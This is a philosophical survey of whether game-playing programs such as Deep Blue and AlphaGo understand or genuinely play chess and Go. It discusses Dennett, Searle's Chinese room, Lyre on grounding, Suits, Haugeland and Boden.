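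Dennett overstated his case when he concluded that there was not yet any evidence that Kasparov's methods were so very different from Deep Blue's. De Groot's masters, thinking aloud, considered only a few moves, and Dennett himself grants that the two players' search trees must have had very different shapes. He is more convincing when he says that a brain has to compute its moves somehow. But he also calls Kasparov's brain a "massively parallel search engine", and strong play doesn't always require search. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays fast games at grandmaster level without it. A brain could therefore be a machine, as Dennett insists, and still choose its moves quite differently from Deep Blue.

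The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, divided reactions to Deep Blue's match into two camps. Alarmists saw Deep Blue as the first of many superhuman minds. Deflationists saw it as an overgrown cash register and thought the match was about as interesting as a pole-vaulter competing with a helicopter. IBM encouraged the second view, and van Gelder suspected that the company did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

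Van Gelder thought both camps were wrong. He argued against the deflationists that the key to good chess is knowing which sequences of moves to ignore, and that Deep Blue used rules of thumb to do this. One rule for finding a checkmate is to look first at the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. The machine follows its instructions blindly, but they contain real knowledge of chess, and van Gelder counted using that knowledge to choose a move as thinking. He thought Deep Blue had a good deal of intelligence, but only in one formal domain.

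Ignoring moves doesn't always take knowledge of chess. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, drops moves by comparing scores. The scores reflect knowledge of chess, but people supplied most of it. Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, complains that critics who treat Deep Blue as an independent creature forget the human ingenuity that went into building it. One could go further and say that the understanding belonged to the designers. That is harder to say of AlphaGo Zero, whose developers gave it the rules but could not have told it most of what it learned about good play.

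### The intentional stance and the early queen

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine is in working order and follows the program step by step, which even the designers of the best programs could no longer do in practice. From the intentional stance, one predicts the machine's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This is an opponent's best hope: to assume that the machine has the goal of winning and information about where the pieces are, and then work out the most reasonable move.

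He thought it a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, since the prediction is the same whether one calls them beliefs or stored information. He said anyone can refuse to take the stance toward the computer "and accept its checkmates". He called the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine exists only to play chess, and he did not claim that it was a full model of a mind.

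Dennett noted that the intentional stance works less well when the machine is better than the person at finding the best move. Today's engines are better at this than anyone, so a person using the stance can predict very reliably who will win, but often not which move Stockfish will play next.

His favourite example came from the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Doing so is usually a mistake, because the opponent can gain time by attacking the queen with less valuable pieces, and the designer said one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from many calculations about other things.

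Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes this story and agrees that the description is useful, but asks what in the program makes it true. He imagines several programs that bring the queen out early. One considers its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if no other move scores well. Its evaluation function rewards aggressive moves, which are hard to find in the opening, so it moves the queen too soon. Another tries to control the centre, but so clumsily that good opponents can force it to defend its knights with the queen. In that case, Cummins says, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

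A third program contains and follows an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins denies that even this program believes anything about its queen, just as a rubber band doesn't believe it should stretch when pulled. He says a system believes something only if it represents the information, can reason from it and can check it against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these conditions than the instruction does.

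These differences would show up against weak opponents who put no pressure on the knights. The clumsy program would leave its queen on its starting square, while the program with the instruction would bring it out anyway. The designer's remark predicts both programs' play well, but only in games against strong players, which are the kind he had in mind.

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

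Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test by which the belief about the queen could count as real, rather than a convenient fiction, even if no line of code corresponds to it. For a pattern to be real, the data must have a description shorter than a complete list. He considers a picture of 900 dots arranged in ten rows, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Stating the rule takes far fewer, even with a list of the dots that break it. But if too many dots break the rule, the description becomes as long as the full list, and the picture no longer has a pattern by this test.

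Dennett then applies the test to a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off. A simple rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, so it can play chess. Somebody who knew only Conway's rule would have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to predict the next move. Somebody who saw a chess player in the pattern could predict it by looking for White's best move. The second person would sometimes be wrong, but would still make money by betting on the moves. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, saying that people have got rich by selling its patterns but never by betting on them.

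Dennett estimates that the intentional stance, which here means assuming that the player is trying to win, usually rules out about 90 per cent of the legal moves, leaving three or four out of 35. Picking out one of 35 equally likely moves takes about 5.1 bits and picking out one of 3.5 takes about 1.8, so the stance saves roughly 3.3 bits a move, or some 130 bits over an ordinary game of 40 moves. Listing the few moves it fails to predict uses up part of the saving, but as long as some is left, the pattern is real by Dennett's test.

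Dennett doesn't think anything inside the player has to match the pattern piece by piece. A bird's wing is built on the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and he thinks the rules of good thinking can work in the same way. He also accepts that two people could describe the same player's beliefs differently and predict its behaviour equally well overall, yet disagree about particular cases, and that there might be no further fact to show which of them was right. Many philosophers dislike this consequence. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in structures in the brain. If Fodor is right, success at predicting a program's moves can't settle whether it understands the game.

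### AlphaGo's move 37

On move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, a move that experts thought looked wrong and later came to admire. Halina (2021) explains in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that Go players learn to play on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence. A stone on the fifth seems to leave the opponent too much room between it and the edge. In an online discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, one contributor recalls that the match commentator, Redmond, automatically moved the stone to where he "knew" it should be. AlphaGo won the game, although one win can't show how much the move contributed.

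Before self-play, the policy network had learned from 28.4 million positions in games between strong players, and it predicted the experts' next move 56 per cent of the time. A network trained this way tends to give a low probability to moves that experts avoid. The search can still select such a move, because it gives a bonus to seldom-tried moves and so eventually examines even unlikely ones.

AlphaGo needs a lot of searching to choose a move that its network rates as unlikely. In an invented example, a position has two moves, and the network gives 99 per cent to the ordinary one and 1 per cent to the strange one. The ordinary move leads to positions worth 0.20 on average. With AlphaGo Zero's formula, the constant c set to 1 and a starting value of zero for the untried move, the search first tries the strange move after about 580 visits to the ordinary one. If it finds positions worth 0.30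 there, it keeps going back, and after about 580 more visits the strange move has been visited more than the ordinary one, so AlphaGo would play it. If the network had given the strange move only 0.1 per cent, the search would first have tried it after about 42,000 visits to the ordinary one.

Lee said after the match that he was most surprised to find that moves people had thought creative were really conventional. Fan Hui, the European champion whom the first AlphaGo had beaten, later wrote with Lucas Baker that AlphaGo's strategy showed "a lack of preconceptions". SciLogs' *Beyond the AI paradox* offers two ways to see the surprising move: AlphaGo pushed beyond conventional thinking, as creative people do, or an algorithm that maximises its chance of winning happened to produce something unexpected. If McDermott is right, both descriptions can be true, because any creative act has an uncreative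 mechanism behind it. It is more useful to ask what kind of mechanism AlphaGo has.

### Halina: planning without general understanding

Halina answers by applying the standards that psychologists use for animals. They say an animal shows insight when it finds the complete solution to a new problem without trial and error. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a long string. A raven pulled up a length of string, stood on the slack and repeated this until it reached the food, all on its first trial. Researchers think this kind of insight requires the ability to run through a series of actions in one's head and an understanding of general properties of things, such as weight and rigidity.

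She credits AlphaGo with something like the first ability. Its search tries out moves in simulated games, drops the ones that turn out badly, and can judge a move it has never played. Psychologists use "trial and error" to mean trials in the world, so the term doesn't cover this search, despite the huge number of moves it tries. If a raven tries out its pulls and steps in its head, it is doing the same sort of thing.

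AlphaGo lacks the second ability. It plays only on a 19 by 19 board under Chinese rules, with 7.5 extra points for White. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. A human player can usually adapt to this after hearing the rule, but AlphaGo can't play the variant successfully. Halina therefore concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight found in animals.

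She does credit AlphaGo with what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the way people conceive of a problem. Go players rely on proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat". Such proverbs help people learn, but they can also stop them from seeing other possibilities. Something similar happens when psychologists ask people to attach a candle to a wall using some matches and a box of tacks. Few think of tacking up the box as a shelf, because they see it as a container. AlphaGo went against the proverb by introducing a sequence called the giant crawl, in which it plays along the second line again and again.

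Halina makes a good case that AlphaGo changed how people think about Go. It is less clear whether the program itself was creative, because the change was in human thinking, and telescopes have also changed how astronomers think. But unlike a telescope, AlphaGo found the new moves, compared them with the usual ones and chose them, which is a large part of what people admire in a creative player. It didn't know it was breaking with tradition, but the same might be true of a self-taught human player.

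### Reading minds into single moves

Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue shows how this way of thinking can go wrong. In the second game of their 1997 match, the computer outplayed him in what Chabris calls, in *Brave New Chess World*, a masterpiece of subtle strategy. Asked whether he suspected human help, Kasparov brought up Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona had credited to the hand of God. After the fifth game, he demanded that the arbiter seal Deep Blue's logs and said that the machine "makes decisions that still cannot be made by any computer". The appeals committee and nearly all independent observers found no evidence of cheating.

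Kasparov was right about the quality of the moves but apparently wrong to suspect that a person was behind them. He saw judgement in them and assumed that only a person could have judgement. The final move of the same game did not fit that explanation. Deep Blue could have won by exchanging queens, but it allowed a draw, which Kasparov missed when he resigned.

An odd move by Deep Blue in the first game is another warning, because people later said a bug caused it. If so, anyone who saw a deep plan behind the move was mistaken.

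Researchers who study animals have the same problem. A crow called Betty bent a wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She seemed to understand what hooks do. But, as Halina recounts, Betty sometimes tried to use the wrong end of the wire, and researchers later found that making hooked tools is part of her species' natural behaviour. Researchers do not yet know whether the crows follow a fixed routine or something more flexible.

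A defender of the programs can reply that these cases show only how little one can learn from a single move. Kasparov blundered in the opening of the last game, apparently because he played a different move from the one he had prepared. A spectator who looked for a deep plan in that move would have been just as wrong, but nobody concluded from it that Kasparov didn't understand chess. Dennett also said in 1971 that predictions from the intentional stance fail when a machine breaks down or its design has a weakness.

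This reply is reasonable when there are enough games to tell a habit from an accident. Kasparov had only a handful, and Hartmann notes that Deep Blue played few games against few opponents before IBM retired it. Chabris thought that chess masters who had never seen the second and sixth games would guess that a grandmaster had played White and a computer Black, when in fact the computer had played White. He did not report testing this. Even if he was right, the masters would have been judging two of the machine's best games, and the positions a player handles badly show at least as much about its understanding.

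## The view that the symbols mean nothing to the machine

The American philosopher John Searle thought that no record of games, however long, could show that a program understands chess. He was willing to grant that computers would one day do everything their admirers predicted, but he objected that a computer only handles symbols, which mean nothing to it. To show this, he asked people to imagine doing the computer's work themselves, as Turing had done decades earlier when he worked through a chess program by hand.

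### Turing's paper machine and the Chinese room

In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing described a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand from written instructions. He said he had written one that played chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the paper machine as a forerunner of Searle's argument, because the person following the instructions need not know how to play chess. They might receive a string such as "QKP2 - QKP3", work through the steps and write down another string without realising that either is a chess move. Searle used a similar set-up to argue that computers understand none of what they do.

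Searle published his argument in 1980, using the example of a program by the Yale researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes how Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to decide which ones to pass back. The people outside call these characters questions and answers, though he doesn't know that. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing more than he has in the room.

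He later set out the argument in steps. Programs are formal, which means they work on the shapes of symbols. Minds have contents, since a thought is about something. Rules for handling shapes (syntax) are not enough to give the shapes a meaning (semantics). Therefore running a program is not enough to give anything a mind. The story of the room is meant to support the claim about syntax, and most of the controversy is over whether it does.

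Searle accepted that machines could think. He regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he thought an artificial machine could in principle think too, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

### The chess room

Searle applied the argument to chess in *I Married a Computer* (1999), an essay in The New York Review of Books on a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was really thinking during its match with Kasparov, perhaps more than Kasparov was.

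In Searle's version, a man who doesn't know how to play chess is locked in a room. He receives symbols that mean nothing to him, though they represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up in a book what to do with them and passes back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins. The people outside say that he understands chess and must be a good player, and Searle says they are totally mistaken. If running the program isn't enough to make the man understand chess, it isn't enough to make any computer understand it either.

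Searle then asked what Deep Blue had been thinking about and answered, "Certainly not about chess", because it could not know that its symbols represented chess positions. He said it was not thinking about numbers either, for the same reason. To the computer, the symbols could have stood for baseball plays, dance steps or nothing at all. Kasparov, by contrast, was consciously looking at a board, planning his strategy and no doubt thinking about earlier matches and what it would mean to lose. Searle thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

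Searle did not object to calling Deep Blue more intelligent at chess than Kasparov, as long as this means only that it gets better results. In that sense, a pocket calculator is more intelligent at arithmetic than its owner. He thought this kind of intelligence depends on the people who build and use the machine, just as a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one.

The book in the room would have to be very large. According to Searle, IBM claimed that Deep Blue scored positions on about 8,000 factors. A man who examined one position a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to get through the 200 million that Deep Blue examined in a second. Searle replied to a similar complaint about the Chinese room that he had never supposed a man could carry out the program, and that billions of steps would produce no more meaning than a few. He may be right, but readers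 who feel certain that nothing in the room understands chess are probably picturing a man with a few slips of paper, and their certainty is weaker evidence about a process so far from anything they can picture.

Searle addressed neural networks before AlphaGo existed. He argued that any computation such a network carries out can also be done by manipulating symbols, so using a network doesn't affect his argument. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, whose network is a long series of multiplications and additions that a person with enough time could do on paper. If Searle's argument works against Deep Blue, it works against every program described so far.

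### Who or what is supposed to understand

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and all his notes, and the whole system may understand what he doesn't. Kurzweil made this reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999. He compared the man to a computer's central processor and wrote that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes. He gave himself as an example, since he understood English even though none of his neurons did.

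Searle answers that the man could learn the book by heart, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room, so that the whole system is inside him. In the Chinese case, he still wouldn't know which word means "hamburger". In the chess case, he could beat anyone who gave him their moves in the right code, but he would truthfully tell them that he had never learned to play.

In a draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) accepted the story of the man who memorises the rules but drew the opposite conclusion. Computers often run one program that carries out the instructions of another, and the two can have quite different abilities. McCarthy called the man's ordinary personality Man1 and the process he carries out in his head Man2, and argued that only Man2 knows Chinese. He said nobody would find this strange if people often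 ran several minds at once.

Searle's answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding that went on inside him, and McCarthy denies that. So memorising the book doesn't refute the reply. But McCarthy hasn't shown that Man2 understands anything, only that asking Man1 is a poor way to find out. To decide whether Man2 understands, one would need to know whether following rules for symbols can be enough for understanding, which is what the story was supposed to settle.

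Kurzweil also accused Searle of arguing in a circle. Searle had written that the man understands nothing of chess because "he is just a computer", which takes for granted that computers don't understand. Searle replied that in the Chinese case he began from the fact that he knows no Chinese and couldn't learn it by carrying out a program. His wording about chess was careless, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because one can stipulate that the man has never learned the game.

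The man might not remain ignorant, however. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a blog commentary on the essay, predicts that after enough practice he would notice that some of the symbols looked like coordinates. He might draw a grid to keep track of them, give each kind of piece its own mark and start recognising patterns. The blogger asks at what point the man would really be playing chess.

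Searle could reply that the man would then be learning chess as a codebreaker learns a cipher, by being curious about the symbols, whereas his claim was only about what someone gets from running the program. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Searle would concede that the symbols contain enough for a curious man to work out the game. It is much less clear that the man could work out what a hamburger is from Chinese characters alone.

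### What a knight means

Searle treats the chess room as a variation on the Chinese room, but the meaning of a chess piece is unlike the meaning of most Chinese words. When a knight goes missing, people use a coin or a salt cellar in its place. Germans call the knight a jumper and the French call the bishop a fool, but they play the same game as everyone else. ImperialViolet extends the argument by replacing the pieces with numbered bits of paper, then the board with a grid pictured in your head, and finally the grid with more numbers that record the positions. You are still playing chess, and by the end you are handling something that looks a lot like what a computer handles.

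A knight is whatever moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, jumps over anything in between and captures what it lands on. A program that plays legal chess has to treat one of its symbols this way. If the rules give a knight all its meaning, the program is not missing anything that the symbol stands for. The Chinese word for "tree" is different because it refers to trees, and nobody could learn what a tree is from rules about which characters may follow which.

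Many philosophers have suggested that a computer's words could gain meaning if the computer were put inside a robot, with cameras and arms to connect its symbols to real things such as trees. Searle replies that the camera's signals would only be more symbols to the man in the Chinese room. Whoever is right about words, chess seems not to need the robot. A camera might help a machine find a wooden knight, but people can play chess without seeing the board or pieces.

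The same feature of games also counts against Searle's claim that Deep Blue's symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In *Scientific American*, he had similarly imagined the man in the Chinese room getting bored and deciding to read the characters as chess moves. McCarthy replied that codebreakers know such reinterpretations don't work. If the character for "dog" means IBM in one sentence, it has to mean IBM in the next one too, and the text soon stops making sense. A simple English cipher that replaces each letter with another usually has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters.

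Any interpretation that fits all the moves in a few hundred chess games ends up describing chess in other words. Someone who tried to read the record of those games as baseball would need a sport with 64 places and 32 players, some of whom always move like knights, and that would no longer be baseball. A dance might fit if the floor were marked out in squares and a dancer left the floor whenever another landed on her square, but the dancers would then be acting out games of chess.

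Searle answers that a printed rule book also gives the knight its full role, and nobody thinks the book understands chess. Even if the symbols can be read in only one way, someone still has to read them. This seems right about the book, but a program also applies the rule, and takes account of what the knight could do next when it chooses a move. Searle would say that applying a rule without being conscious of it is still not understanding, because he held that a mental state's meaning is tied to consciousness. His case against Deep Blue then depends on his view of consciousness, and no longer on the objection that the symbols have nothing to refer to.

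### Lyre: does AlphaGo actually play Go?

The German philosopher Holger Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, tries to say more exactly what game programs lack. He starts from grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The psychologist Stevan Harnad had illustrated the problem of grounding by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary. The learner would go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching a meaning.

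Lyre denies that Deep Blue really plays chess, and he thinks we can say so before asking about meaning. Deep Blue won by calculating and by using rules of thumb that people had given it. Human players can't calculate as much, so they have to rely on intuition they have developed through their own training. AlphaGo did learn for itself, so Lyre thinks its case is harder.

Lyre illustrates this with an earlier DeepMind program that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The program discovered that it could dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. It had only processed patterns of pixels, never a real ball or wall. But it may have learned to pick out a stable pattern that behaves as the ball does in the game, and Lyre thinks this could be all the meaning the game requires. The same applies to Go, because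 the stones don't refer to anything outside the game.

Lyre distinguishes three kinds of grounding. He calls causal grounding "referential" in the 2019 paper, and compares game programs with translation programs such as Google Translate.

| Grounding | Where a symbol gets its meaning | AlphaGo | Translation programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Its role among the other symbols | Yes | Yes |
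| Causal | Contact with the things it refers to | No | Indirect, through texts by people who have had such contact |
| Social | A practice that people share | No | Rudimentary, through the same texts |

Lyre bases his answer about AlphaGo on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that words get their meaning from how people use them together. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. A man there does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre argues that the man is not calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics for him to belong to, and that AlphaGo likewise doesn't play Go, because it has no part in the public practice of the game. Lyre calls Wittgenstein's ideas radical and controversial, but his later paper on language models, *Understanding AI* (2024), applies the same conclusion to every chess program.

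A critic could point out that Deep Blue, which Lyre describes as using a "look-up tree", mostly worked out its moves during the game, apart from its openings, rather than retrieving stored ones. Lyre also allows that Deep Blue may have functional grounding in the roles of the chess pieces. If that covers everything essential to meaning within a game, the fact that engineers supplied Deep Blue's knowledge seems a weak reason to deny that the symbols mean anything to it. As Dennett pointed out, Kasparov also got much of his knowledge from other people.

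Lyre's use of Wittgenstein is also open to question. The passage he quotes ends with Wittgenstein asking whether we ought to say that the man is calculating, and Lyre supplies the "no" himself. Even if he is right about the two-minute man, AlphaGo's situation was different. It played Lee Sedol in public, under rules that both sides had accepted, and professionals studied its moves afterwards. Lyre could say that only the people were taking part in the practice, and that AlphaGo was something they used in it, but he would then need to explain what taking part requires. The next section considers one proposal, that a player must be committed to the rules.

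Lyre grants translation programs some social grounding because they learned from texts that people wrote. AlphaGo first learned from human games, which are as much a part of human practice as any text, so by his standard it should have a little social grounding too. AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, should have none, yet it is the better player. Lyre also says that grounding comes in degrees, which fits badly with a flat denial that AlphaGo plays.

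Some of these problems disappear if we separate understanding the moves from being a player. AlphaGo could understand everything a stone can do on the board without taking part in a human pastime. Lyre's argument about functional roles supports the claim that it could understand the moves, and his argument from Wittgenstein supports the claim that it could do so without being a player.

### Could any game count against this view?

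Searle's view implies nothing about how well a program will play. He wrote that once you know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is "no evidence at all" for consciousness. Even a program that won every game, explained its moves and insisted that it understood them would not change his mind. He pointed out that he could already program his own computer to print that it was conscious.

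It follows that bad play can't support Searle's view either, since on that view a program understands just as little when it plays brilliantly. Someone may fairly take an absurd blunder as a sign that the program doesn't understand the position, but that is a different argument from Searle's.

This means that anyone who wants to change Searle's mind has to attack his claim about syntax or show that brains produce meaning by computing, because another game of chess won't do it. It doesn't make him wrong. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. Kurzweil gave behaviour more weight. He argued that anything that didn't understand a language would soon give itself away to a competent questioner. In chess, the questioner would be an opponent who set up strange positions, and a program that kept finding good moves in them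 would pass.

Lyre's account is easier to test. He suggests that researchers could look inside a network for patterns that play the part of a ball or a racket, and others have since looked for chessboards in this way (see the later section). If they found none, he would have less reason to credit the program with functional grounding. Social grounding depends partly on what a system does with other people. Lyre expects that a future machine could join in human conversation so fully that there would be no good reason to deny that its words had meaning. He might have changed his answer about AlphaGo if it had argued with Lee after the match about where Lee went wrong, but not if it had simply won all five games.

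## The view that a machine cannot play because winning means nothing to it

A program could understand everything a stone can do on the board and still not be playing Go, if playing requires an attitude that programs lack. Philosophers who argue this way disagree about what that attitude is. Bernard Suits and John Haugeland thought that players have a special relation to the rules, while Margaret Boden thought that machines have no stake in the result. A program might meet one of these requirements but not the other.

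### Suits: unnecessary obstacles

Suits taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo and is best known for *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines game-playing. He had already given the definition and explained its parts in *The Elements of Sport* (1973).

Every game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or crossing a line ahead of the other runners. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it. Golfers may not drop the ball into the hole by hand, and runners may not cut across the infield. In ordinary life people accept such restrictions only for some further reason, for instance because the short cut is dangerous. Players accept them just so that the game can take place, and Suits called this the lusory attitude, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. He defined playing a game as trying to reach its goal under such rules and with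 this attitude, or, more briefly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

He illustrates the attitude with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and is annoyed to learn that a rule forbids the quickest way, through B. He asks Jones, who is also on his way to C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses, because he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there before Robinson does, without going through B. Smith, who knows nothing about games, can't see the point, even when Jones mentions a race.

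Chess fits the definition a little awkwardly, because checkmate is hard to describe without mentioning how the pieces move. In *Chess is Not a Game*, Vossen (2008) argued from Suits's own terms that chess is not a game. But anyone can set up a checkmate on a board in a few seconds without playing an opponent. The rules of chess forbid that shortcut, much as the rules of golf forbid carrying the ball to the hole.

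AlphaZero always follows the rules of chess, but it is hard to say that it accepts them. Its developers programmed it to give every illegal move a probability of zero, so its search never examines one. Unlike Jones, who could go through B but chooses not to, AlphaZero never has an illegal move available to choose.

For Suits, the lusory attitude doesn't require enjoying the game or hoping for a prize. A professional who is bored with chess and plays to pay the rent still accepts that his rooks can't move diagonally, because without such rules there would be no game to play. Suits also distinguishes winning a race from taking part in it, and a runner may enter only to take part. If Suits is right, someone can play without caring much who wins.

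It also doesn't matter if a player cares about nothing except the game. Suits imagines a racing driver who runs over a child on the track because leaving it would disqualify him. Suits argues that the driver has done something terrible but is still playing, because he has kept to the rules of the race, though people may want to say that racing is no longer a game for him. AlphaZero's lack of interests outside chess would therefore not disqualify it either. If it fails Suits's test, the reason is that it never accepted any rules.

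Being unable to break the rules may not prevent AlphaZero from playing chess. Many people now play on websites that reject illegal moves, so they can't break the rules either, and they are certainly playing. Unlike AlphaZero, though, they would complain if the website mistakenly let an opponent's bishop jump over a pawn.

### Haugeland: holding the pieces to the rules

Haugeland, an American philosopher, gave such complaints a central place in *Truth and Rule-Following*, an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998). He wanted to explain how people can be wrong about things that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, and he used chess as his model. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical paper on the book, describes the two kinds of skill he thought this requires. Mundane skills let a player recognise the pieces, move them and notice a check. Constitutive skills let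 a player tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules.

Suppose you see one of your opponent's bishops on a white square, and later you see the other one on a white square too, although no pawn has been promoted. Each observation is plausible on its own, but each side starts with one bishop on each colour, and bishops move only diagonally, so the rules don't allow both observations to be correct. Either you have misread a square or somebody has knocked a piece out of place. Haugeland thought that this is how the pieces can show a player to be mistaken, because the player's observations conflict under the rules.

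It works only if the player is committed to the rules. Someone who simply decided that bishops sometimes change colour would never find a mistake. Haugeland wrote elsewhere in the book that people who take such standards seriously insist on them. When something violates the standards, they find out what went wrong and fix it, or they end up "giving up the game".

The part of Haugeland's argument about chess does not mention computers, but in 1979 he had written that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. AlphaZero's network seems to support this view. If someone fed it a board with three white kings, it would return a value and a set of move probabilities as usual, whereas a human player would laugh or ask who had tampered with the board.

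A programmer could easily add a check that stopped the program whenever the position was impossible, and ordinary chess software already rejects illegal moves. This gives a machine some of what Haugeland asks for. It would still not try to find out whether the fault lay in the board, the camera or the rule book, and nothing would be at stake for it in getting the answer right. But a five-year-old learning the game misses many illegal moves, including her own. Either she is not playing yet, or a player's commitment to the rules can be partial, in which case a program might have some of it.

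The critical paper objects to Haugeland on other grounds. He held that changing the constitutive standards means changing the game, so the standards can't turn out to be false. This reasoning is strange when applied to cats, because if all cats turned out to be robots, people would conclude that they had been wrong about cats, not that cats had never existed. But the paper grants that his account is plausible for chess, where a piece that moves differently belongs to a different game.

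People also enforce the rules on one another. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland, stresses this social side of following rules. At a tournament, an arbiter does much of this enforcement, and in AlphaGo's matches people did all of it.

### Boden: no needs, so nothing at stake

Boden, a British philosopher of artificial intelligence, thought the problem was more basic than the rules. Her essay *Robot says: Whatever* begins with John Marcher, a Henry James character who believes that something sets him apart from everyone else. It turns out to be that nobody has ever mattered to him. Boden wrote that this makes him unlike other people but not unlike AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

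The abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, the talk behind the essay, argues that people care because they have needs, and that they accept goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have "no real goals either". Boden had in mind the needs listed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, which run from food and shelter through safety, love and esteem to self-fulfilment.

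*Three rules for any article on AI* (Taylor, 2018), a blog post that quotes Boden's essay at length, includes her example of a man queuing to buy a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to paint the loaf, test it for poison, use it in a religious ritual or impress a guest with his sandwiches. His goal makes sense only as part of a much larger set of wants. Kasparov's wish to beat Deep Blue was likewise tied to his pride and reputation, and Boden noted that losing devastated him. She wrote that AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat Lee Sedol and that Stockfish felt no humiliation when it lost to AlphaZero.

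The way AlphaGo works gives her some support. DeepMind did not let the program keep learning during the match with Lee, so its four wins and one defeat did not change its weights, while Lee had to sleep between games knowing the score.

A contributor to the website Edge attributes the human desire to win to natural selection, which gave people drives that helped them pass on their genes. Machines have no such history, and the contributor thinks they don't care at all about winning. *The next move*, a comment in Prospect on Kasparov's defeat, argued that Deep Blue no more deserved words like "brilliance" than a storm cloud or a chainsaw does.

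Boden claims both that AlphaGo feels nothing when it wins and that it has no goals, and these claims need separate support. Few people would dispute the first. The second follows only if every real goal rests on a need, and her critics challenge her on this point. Taylor complains that she accuses others of assuming that machines can have goals they care about, but herself assumes that they can't. He asks why nobody could build a machine that had needs. *meh bots* (2018), a reply on another blog, agrees that no present computer has anything like human motivation but argues that Boden gives no good account of what makes human motives special. If social life makes them special, then a child who somehow grew up alone would have no more motives than a computer, which is hard to believe. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, quoted in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world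 because of their lack of emotions*, thinks that a machine might one day have some form of subjective experience, though he admits that this would be hard to verify.

Games are an awkward case for the claim that goals rest on needs. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, describes a golfer called George who has reduced his wife and six children to destitution because he can't stop playing. His golf works against most of the needs Maslow lists. Boden could reply that it satisfies his need for esteem or self-fulfilment, and perhaps it does. But almost any human wish would fit one of these broad categories, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence against her.

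### A game made for human weaknesses

Halpern, writing in The American Scholar, goes further than any of these philosophers in saying that the computer "does not play chess at all". He argues that chess evolved over centuries into a test of specifically human strengths and weaknesses. It tests whether players can concentrate, remember, and sit still for hours without tiring, all of which a computer does without difficulty. It also tests whether they can recognise that a position resembles one they have met before. In his view, Deep Blue largely did not need this skill because it analysed every position from scratch at great speed.

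The point about resemblance fits Deep Blue fairly well but not later programs. A policy network assesses new positions using what it has learned from millions of others, and without this AlphaZero's search would have little to guide its choice of which moves to examine. Chess doesn't always require stamina, since people also play it by post, with days to think about each move and no need to sit still. If a grandmaster had a perfect memory and never got tired, her opponents might call it unfair, but they would still say she was playing.

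The philosopher Alva Noë makes a similar argument without tying it to particular weaknesses. In *Rage against the machine*, he complains that people who think about games in terms of computation see only the clear rules and the score, when games are also contests that expose the people in them. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë says a game in which this couldn't happen would not be recognisable as a human one. People use computers to play their games, he writes, but computers have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

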